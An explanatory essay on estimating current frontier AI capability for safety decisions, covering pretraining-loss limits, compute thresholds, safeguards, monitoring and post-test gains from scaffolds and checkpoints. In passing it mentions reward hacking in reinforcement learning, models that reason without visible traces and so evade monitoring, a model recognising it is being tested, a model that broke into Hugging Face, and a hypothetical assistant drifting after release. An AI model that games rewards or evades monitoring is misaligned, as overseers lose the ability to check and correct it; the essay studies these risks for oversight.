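Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that labs rarely share it. Kaplan mainly discusses loss as a basis for limits on development, but it could also help a nowcast because it is available early, like the business surveys that helped GDP nowcasts. However, it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. According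 to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5. A forecaster would need a separate term for later training, and could compare losses only within one company, because each company measures them with its own code.

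Some disclosures are better evidence of the rate of progress than of its level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. If the share of research done by AI rose quickly, a forecaster might raise the drift or just widen its error bars. Widening the error bars is safer, because nobody yet knows how that share translates into index points. METR found that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

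Prices don't measure how capable a model is, so they have no loading on the factor. The forecaster would combine them with the spending curves from view two to estimate what an attacker can now do with a given budget. Each nowcast therefore has to be made for a stated budget, and the estimate for a $10 attacker can rise in a week when nobody releases a model, if prices fall.

Incident reports are the hardest to interpret. Using data on 21 organisations, Epoch AI found that reports of serious software vulnerabilities exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered those partners up to $100 million in credits to look for weaknesses, and with that much spending, earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses. Unless forecasters can adjust for effort, they should change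 a nowcast only a little in response to such an increase. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a public tool for exploring vulnerability data, which should make such adjustments easier to attempt.

Selective reporting affects several of these inputs. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores, and tries to limit the bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which also include unflattering scores. A nowcaster could also treat the absence of a score the developer usually reports as weak evidence, though the right adjustment depends on why it is missing. If a developer has always reported a cyber benchmark but omits it from its newest system card, the model might have done worryingly well, or the benchmark might have become too easy.

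Capability also behaves differently from economic growth. In the GDP example, the factor tends to return to its average, so the variance of the estimate could never rise above 1, however long the forecaster went without data. Capability accumulates. The prediction step becomes

predicted *C* = *C* + drift

predicted variance = variance + added variance

and the variance keeps growing until somebody produces new evidence.

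### What an archive would have to keep

Like a GDP nowcast, a capability nowcast would need an archive of vintages, meaning the data as published at each date. Epoch AI explains that index scores change when it refits its statistical model, even for AI models with no new results. Comparing two published tables shows how much the scores change. The first column comes from an Epoch AI table whose newest model dates from December 2025, and the second comes from the Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026.

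| Model | Older table | September 2026 table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed places. Llama 3-70B, a model from April 2024, gained 3.4 points, about as much as the frontier gains in three months. All these changes fall within the older table's error bars, so they are no reason to distrust the index.

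For each reading, the archive would hold:

- the score as first published, and each later correction
- the dates of the test, its publication and the model's release
- the exact version of the model, with its scaffold and token budget
- the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success
- who ran the test, and whether they had promised to publish the result either way

The model checkpoint and the document version can both matter. Early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview sometimes used an early checkpoint of Mythos, which was about equal to GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has a change log in which Anthropic (2026) corrected its account of how it had graded one benchmark. Someone who saved only the latest version of the card would not know what readers believed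 before the correction.

The archive would also need to keep the methods. In November 2026, Epoch AI required results on at least two benchmarks in a domain before publishing a score for it. By December, it also required the model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of them, which excludes results too near the top or bottom to be informative. The change seems sensible, but it could make a domain score disappear even if the model had not changed. With enough vintages, researchers could apply Mankiw and Shapiro's test to the index to see whether its revisions add news or remove noise.

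### A worked update

Suppose a developer tested the best available model three months ago and estimated its cyber capability at 160, on an invented scale that works like Epoch's. The estimate has a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2, which is close to what Epoch's interval implies for Fable 5. Suppose also that officials have decided a model above 167 would be dangerous without extra safeguards.

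Nobody has run a full test since. At 14 points a year, three months of drift adds 3.5 points, so the predicted level is 163.5. The forecaster also raises the variance by 1.5, to 5.5, because progress might have been faster or slower than usual.

Then an outside group publishes results for a new model on a few cyber benchmarks. Converted to the same scale, the results imply a capability of 168, with a variance of 9. The news is 168 − 163.5, or 4.5 points. Its weight is 5.5/(5.5 + 9), or 0.38, so the estimate rises by 1.7 points to 165.2. The variance falls to 3.4.

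| Estimate | Level | Variance | Chance that capability exceeds 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, unadjusted | 160 | 4 | 0.02% |
| With three months' drift | 163.5 | 5.5 | 7% |
| With the new signal | 165.2 | 3.4 | 17% |

The forecaster gets the last column by dividing the distance to the threshold by the standard deviation. For the old test, that is 7/2, or 3.5 standard deviations, which a normally distributed value exceeds about once in 4,300 cases. After the update, the threshold is about one standard deviation away.

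Most of the movement towards the threshold came from the drift, before any new evidence arrived. The new signal was above the threshold and, taken alone, implied a 63% chance of danger. The nowcast puts the chance at 17% because a few benchmarks are a less reliable guide than a full test, even one that is three months old. Under a rule to retest once the chance of danger reaches 5%, the developer should have started a new test before the signal appeared.

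The 17% depends heavily on assumptions that the forecaster has to choose. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that capability exceeds 167 |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 17% |
| Drift of 1.5 points instead of 3.5 | 5% |
| Added variance of 6 instead of 1.5 | 30% |
| Signal too high by 2 points, and the forecaster corrects for it | 8% |
| Same signal counted twice by mistake | 26% |
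| Threshold uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3 | 31% |

A drift of 1.5 points over three months is Epoch's older rate of 6 points a year. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of growth curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, but several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Those three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A faster drift therefore seems reasonable for hacking but would be harder to defend for laboratory biology.

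The added variance has to allow for long pauses and sudden jumps. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-4's March 2023 score remained the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend. A forecaster who adds too little variance will be overconfident after every quiet quarter and give too little weight to the first sign of a jump.

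A forecaster can easily count the same evidence more than once. A developer's benchmark score may appear in its system card, on a public leaderboard and inside an index, and the filter will treat these as three independent readings unless the forecaster accounts for the overlap. Two different benchmarks can also share an error if the developer trained its model on problems similar to those in both. The forecaster has to estimate how strongly the errors are correlated, or combine related scores into one reading before the update.

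Assuming a normal distribution matters most for small probabilities. With a distribution of the same variance but fatter tails (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom), the unadjusted chance rises from 0.02% to 0.4%, while the final chance falls from 17% to 12%. So "well under 1%" would be a fairer description of what the old test showed than 0.02%.

The threshold makes the largest difference in the table. Officials in the example treat 167 as a known value, but a real developer would have to estimate it from a few expensive trials and a lot of expert judgement. Better data on current models would narrow the error bars around 165.2 but would not reduce the uncertainty about 167.

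## View four: base decisions on rules that need no current estimate

Even a perfect nowcast would not have settled the decision for the officials in that example, because they didn't know exactly what level of capability was dangerous. People who hold the fourth view also doubt that the nowcast would be accurate. They expect capability estimates always to lag behind the models, and want to base decisions on things that somebody can count, control or watch today.

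The lag exists partly because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives index scores that Anthropic published in December for three unreleased models. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which came out in June and August, were 4.7 points apart. At that pace, 6.9 points is more than two months of progress, and a nowcast built from public models could have missed all of it even if it was exactly right about those models.

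Better access would not remove all the delay, because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Economists needed later data to tell a temporary dip in output from a slower trend. Similarly, testers may not learn what a model could have done at release until thousands of users have built tools for it, and by then its successor is on sale.

A decision-maker could instead limit an input to AI development, presume a model is dangerous until someone shows that it isn't, or rely on safeguards and on monitoring how people use a model after release.

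### A limit on pretraining loss

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the same number.

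In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the finished model doesn't yet exist.

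Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process. A short summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, so a limit there would soon affect real plans.

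Someone still has to choose the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's design partly avoids this problem because it ties each limit to progress in oversight rather than to a forecast of a particular danger. But a company that sets the first limit at 0.70 instead of 0.65 is still guessing what a model at 0.70 could do.

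### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that a limit on loss alone has three drawbacks. The most concrete is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which is how three Claude Sonnet models could have almost the same loss but different index scores. OpenAI's models make the point more sharply, in the figures that 机器之心 reports:

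| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's measure) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan drew the same conclusion from these models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would still improve under such a limit. Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve their pace. They might progress faster than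 that, since they would move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning. Ivanov argues that halving the pace may still be worthwhile.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, without weakening the model produced by reinforcement learning. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

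Outside evaluators with enough access could probably catch the cruder tricks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. Comparing companies would still be hard because, as Mowshowitz points out, the score depends on how a model splits text into tokens and on its training data. Mowshowitz would be content at first to compare each company's models with their own predecessors. That comparison also has a weakness, because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code and newer models train more heavily on code. It is somewhat reassuring that Ivanov found the choice of text made little difference for open models.

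Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and that these could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic ran automated alignment audits on four models that went through the same round of later training. Their misalignment scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

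This evidence gives the fear little support, because the four models differ in the strength of their pretraining. Comparing them suggests that a stronger base does no harm, but doesn't show what happens when a company adds more reinforcement learning to a weak base. Kaplan calls the result preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

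The objection about reinforcement learning seems decisive against using loss alone, and Pachocki did propose other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination is sensible, but it loses much of the limit's appeal, because a company would again need a current estimate of capability to know whether it could proceed.

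A rule based on time would avoid this, because knowing when a waiting period ends requires no estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a company wait a set number of days after training each new frontier model before using it in its own capabilities research, to leave time for evaluation. The difficulty is that researchers can keep working during the wait. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a related warning from Anthropic that, under limits on pretraining, companies could spend the time finding better training methods.

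### Limits on training compute

Training compute is easier to count than loss is to compare. For a language model it is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and inspectors can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran.

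Several laws already rely on training-compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warned that better algorithms would weaken the link between the two.

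On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports McCandlish's view that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

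*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models, but it won't for long.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the estimate used earlier for safety margins, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction would cover more developers whose models pose no unusual danger. The people who set a compute threshold therefore need a current estimate of capability,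 even though the people who apply it don't.

Developers can also replace some training compute with compute at the time of use (inference compute). *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) studied this for a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The paper's worked example, a test of graduate-level science, implies a smaller increase. To reach the same score, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, 14 times as many.

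At 25 to 1, a model held to 10²⁴ training operations would need about 600 times the inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁶. It might never catch up, because scores in the study stopped rising beyond some number of tokens for models of every period. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a cap on training would still hold back capability. That seems right for the question-and-answer tests that supply much of the data, but less certain for hacking, because all ten models AISI tested on its hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

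The premium also gets cheaper over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. That rate would offset a 25-fold premium in nine months, although some of the fall comes from better training, which a cap might slow. A company could also have a capped model produce high-quality reasoning, train a successor of the same size on it, and repeat the process. The study found that the conditions for such a loop were in place, but could not show whether anyone was running one.

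Defenders of input limits can accept all this and still argue that a limit needs only to slow everyone down, and that a rough rule inspectors can verify may do more good than a precise one that depends on a company's own tests. This is a reasonable case for a strict cap that few would be allowed to exceed, but a weak one for the thresholds in current law, which mostly determine who must file reports.

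### Presuming danger until someone rules it out

A rule can also put the burden of proof on the developer. This burden matters so much because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, tests set only a lower bound on capability. If a test doesn't find a capability, the model may still have it, and the test may have missed it through bad luck or a poor method.

Testers can quantify the uncertainty due to chance. If a model fails 60 independent attempts at a task, they can be 95% confident that its success rate with that set-up is below 5%. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 60 attempts more often than not, and an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would have a 63% chance of at least one success. More runs can reduce this uncertainty, but they don't address the possibility that a better prompt, scaffold or fine-tune would have raised the success rate, because testers can't try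 methods that haven't been thought of yet.

Weak tests lead to too little protection if officials must show danger before they restrict a model, and too much if the developer must show safety. A supporter of the presumption prefers too much protection because a company can remove a safeguard later, but nobody can undo an attack.

Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied AI Safety Level 3, a stronger tier of safeguards, before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic's tests had ruled out the danger for all its earlier models, but Opus 4 did well enough on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the company could not rule it out. Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers in real time, for a narrow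 set of weapons topics. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, also without definitive evidence.

Neither company had to delay its release until experts agreed about the threshold. The drawbacks were also modest. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a version of its classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

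The cost matters because it determines whether a decision-maker can really do without an estimate. A safeguard is worth applying if

chance of danger > cost of the safeguard / harm it would prevent

In an invented example, a filter costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, so it is worth applying if the chance of danger is above 1%. The worked example in view three put that chance at 7% with drift alone, 17% after the new signal and 31% with an uncertain threshold. Officials would apply the filter in all three cases. Keeping the model off the market to prevent the same harm would cost $200 million, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 20%. Officials considering that step would need a current estimate, because 17% and 31% lead to opposite decisions.

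Needless restriction can also be dangerous. A filter that blocked all work on exploits would have stopped some of Anthropic's partners from using Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in software, while attackers could have used another company's model.

Critics of the presumption also object that no model could meet the burden of proof. Read strictly, Barnett and Thiergart's argument applies to a small chatbot as much as to Fable 5.2. Developers avoid this absurd result by comparing models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day but applied the stronger safeguards only to Opus 4. Few people would insist on a new proof for a model that is clearly weaker than one people have used for a year without harm. This reply works, but it relies on a capability test to decide which models the presumption covers. That test can be much rougher than a nowcast because it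 only has to rank two models.

### Safeguards and monitoring after release

A decision-maker can also put more weight on how people use a model and less on what it could do. The developer screens requests, bans accounts that misuse the model, limits the riskiest functions to verified customers, and tightens these controls when incidents occur. Real-world use already reflects the new scaffolds, cheaper tokens and clever prompts that make old tests go out of date, so nobody has to predict them.

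A case from 2025 shows how well this can work and where it falls short. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. It judged that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and notified victims. By then a small number of the intrusions had succeeded, and the public did not learn of the campaign until November.

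The harm came before the report, and reporting rules can't change that. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators addresses part of this problem. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and will verify safety practices and report incidents.

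Monitoring is easier to defend for harms that start small. A developer can release a model to a few trusted users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. Fraud and routine hacking cause many minor incidents that a company can learn from before a major one occurs. Classifiers that block requests in real time can prevent harm as well as record it.

The reply is much weaker for a biological attack. Months may pass between a conversation with a model and an outbreak, and there may be no minor incidents to learn from. Protection then depends almost entirely on the classifiers recognising a dangerous request when it arrives, and their designers have to know which kinds of help would matter to an attacker using that model.

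Monitoring also requires the developer to see how people use its model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy on their own machines, where the developer can't see the conversations. The developer also can't withdraw the copies when it learns of an incident, so the decision to release these models has to be based on evidence gathered beforehand.

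## How much capability appears between a test and a decision

Supporters of the four views disagree first about how much capability appears between a test and a decision. If a model gains little after its test and the frontier barely moves before the decision, a modest safety margin is enough and nobody needs a nowcast. If the gains are large or hard to predict, they can exceed the margin without anyone noticing. Researchers have measured several of these gains, usually one at a time, and their results range from no detectable gain to the equivalent of more than a year of ordinary progress.

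### Compute-equivalent gain

Teaching a model to use a calculator raises one set of scores and teaching it to browse the web raises another, so the two improvements are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the measure used for safety margins in view one, to put them on one scale. If an enhanced model with training compute *C* scores as well as a plain one with *C*′, then

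compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often couldn't find *C*′ exactly. They searched published papers for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound. Toolformer, a model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. It beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, so its gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

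The survey covers five kinds of enhancement. The table gives one example of each, with the one-time compute it requires as a share of the original training compute.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
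| Scaffolding | An agent that divides up tasks and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Practice on coding puzzles that the model wrote itself | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI, which took part in the work, puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks, for a one-time cost often below 0.1% of the training cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute. A fine-tune at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000, so many people who could not train a frontier model could afford to improve one if they had access to its weights.

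These figures are three years old and probably overstate what the same techniques would add today. Developers have built many of the techniques into their products, so testers of a current reasoning model get step-by-step reasoning and tool use without extra effort. The gains are also narrower than those from extra training compute, which tends to help with most things. A calculator, for example, doesn't help with law. Part of the gain also comes from using more compute when the model runs. Rating 100 candidate answers takes about 200 times as much compute per final answer, and a tester following view two would already have measured much of what that compute adds.

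### Adding the gains together

A safety margin has to cover every enhancement that arrives before the next test. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast the total grows, as part of risk-assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. They dated each published technique, guessed its gain on an average task, and worked out a running total for each of the five kinds. Two techniques often do the same job, so they discounted every kind except the largest when they combined them:

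total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

*C*₀ is the gain from the kind that helps most, *C*₁ is the gain from the next most helpful, and so on. *M* measures how well the kinds combine, from 0 to 1. When *M* is 1, the gains multiply in full, and when it is 0, only the largest counts.

With *M* at 0.6, their best guess, the total grew about tenfold a year. They had little evidence for that value, and the result depends heavily on it. The second column below gives their own estimate. The third applies their formula to their totals for each kind by late 2023, and the fourth uses the formula from view one for the life of a margin.

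| *M* | Growth in the total per year | Total gain by late 2023 | Life of a sixfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4× | 1,200 | 16 months |
| 0.6 | 10× | 45,000 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 40× | 2.4 million | 6 months |

The totals in the third column are hard to believe, and Lifland and colleagues tell readers not to take their growth rate too seriously. They also came to doubt compute-equivalent gain as a measure, because even a small improvement has an enormous gain where extra training compute hardly helps, and the gain can be infinite where larger models do worse. The total for one model also can't keep growing forever. They think it is practically impossible, for example, for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They concluded that researchers should run experiments and look mainly at changes in performance, preferably on benchmarks relevant to danger.

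### Experiments on scaffolds

METR (2024) ran such an experiment on versions of GPT-4, using 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, research and question answering. The raw pretrained model, in a simple scaffold, succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

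OpenAI's post-training had therefore added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while METR's own engineering added little. METR says these gains could be too high, because it chose tasks that agents of this strength could sometimes do, which exaggerates the differences between agents, and because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It says they could also be too low, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own service, and because OpenAI had probably not optimised the model for dangerous tasks, so easy gains on those tasks may have remained.

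Much more elaborate scaffolds are now available. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. METR measured the time horizon with each scaffold, then resampled its data many times to see how often the product gave the longer one. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Raising the token budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

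This is good evidence that METR's scores were not badly out of date for lack of a popular scaffold. It is weaker evidence about small gains, because time horizons have wide error bars. METR had not tested GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex, and said only that it doubted the model would more than double the time horizon. A doubling takes four or five months at recent rates, so a smaller gain could still matter where the margin is tight. The products are also designed for a human to check in from time to time, which doesn't happen in METR's tests. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

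In the forum discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one contributor argued that even the best scaffold of three years from now might not change the results drastically, because METR had gained less from months of work on scaffolds than from waiting for developers to improve post-training. The contributor worried more about post-training, because reasoning models had shown that older models had a lot of unused potential. This distinction between scaffolds and post-training seems right for general agents but doesn't hold as well for hacking.

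### What $36 bought an attacker

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) examines how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help in eight hours on one H100 chip, which would cost less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and the test consisted of hacking challenges from a competition for high school students. The attacker could use the eight hours for more or longer attempts, automatic changes to the prompt or scaffold, or fine-tuning the model on its own successes.

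The original agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. Part of the improvement came from trying again. If the agent had a 58% chance on every challenge, a second attempt alone would have raised its success rate to 82%. Repetition helps less in practice because real challenges vary in difficulty. Wei and colleagues found that revising the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating the same attempt.

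They recommend that testers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and that testers show it has stopped. Doing so would measure part of this gain during the test. The gain also depends on the target. An attacker can retry indefinitely against a file on their own machine, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. With only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more resources and raised the score less within this budget.

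The time-horizon formula allows a rough comparison of these experiments. With a slope near 1, a model's odds of success at a task are proportional to its horizon. METR's scaffold work raised the odds from 0.43 to 0.61, a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to about half a doubling of the horizon. The last column converts each factor into months, using the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for cyber in February. The Naptime result also appears in the opening discussion of missed capability.

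| Change | Success before | Success after | Factor in the odds | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 1.4 | 2 months |
| $36 of compute on a hacking agent | 58% | 81% | 3 | 8 months |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | 8 | 14 months |
| Naptime's scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 71% | 47 | 26 months |

The estimates in months are very approximate, since the slope comes from another set of tasks and the models are old. But the differences between them suggest that the gain after a test depends heavily on how good the test was. METR compared one competent general agent with another and found little difference. The two hacking projects found larger gains, but they started from a weak or hurried agent and gave it tools or retries suited to tasks where success is obvious. A developer that has already tried specialised tools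 and many attempts can reasonably keep a smaller margin for later scaffolds than one that ran a standard agent once.

### Later checkpoints

Further training by the developer can change a model much more than a new scaffold does. The GPT-4 experiment suggests this, and the gap between GPT-4o and o1, two models with equal pretraining loss, confirms it. The developer can also train a model further without changing its product name.

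AISI's reports on Claude Mythos Preview are the clearest case. In April 2026, the model became the first to complete the range The Last Ones. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of the frontier.

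Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A model at the low end of that range would fail ten attempts in a row about half the time, so luck might explain some of the difference between the checkpoints on Cooling Tower, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the newer checkpoint was also stronger on AISI's other cyber tests. Whatever the exact size of the difference, a decision-maker who relied on the April report in May was using results from an older checkpoint with the same model name.

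A model's score can change without its capability changing. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing, say AI researchers* reported that GPT-4's success rate on a question about prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had become less capable. Its response to certain prompts had changed, and users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. A developer that reruns old prompts on a new checkpoint and sees a lower score may therefore conclude that the model is safer, when a small change of wording would restore the result.

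### Systems that learn after release

Both problems assume that there are separate versions to test. Today a developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, and users' conversations leave the weights alone until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the freezing stopped. A model that learned continuously would change its weights while people used it. (This differs from a chatbot that remembers a user's name, which looks up a stored note and leaves the weights unchanged.)

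The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from six months of conversations. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object to its refusals, usually because their purpose is honest, and it gradually learns to refuse less often. Nobody attacked the system or decided to update it, but the original test report no longer describes the current model. If each customer's copy learned separately, there could be thousands of different models to test.

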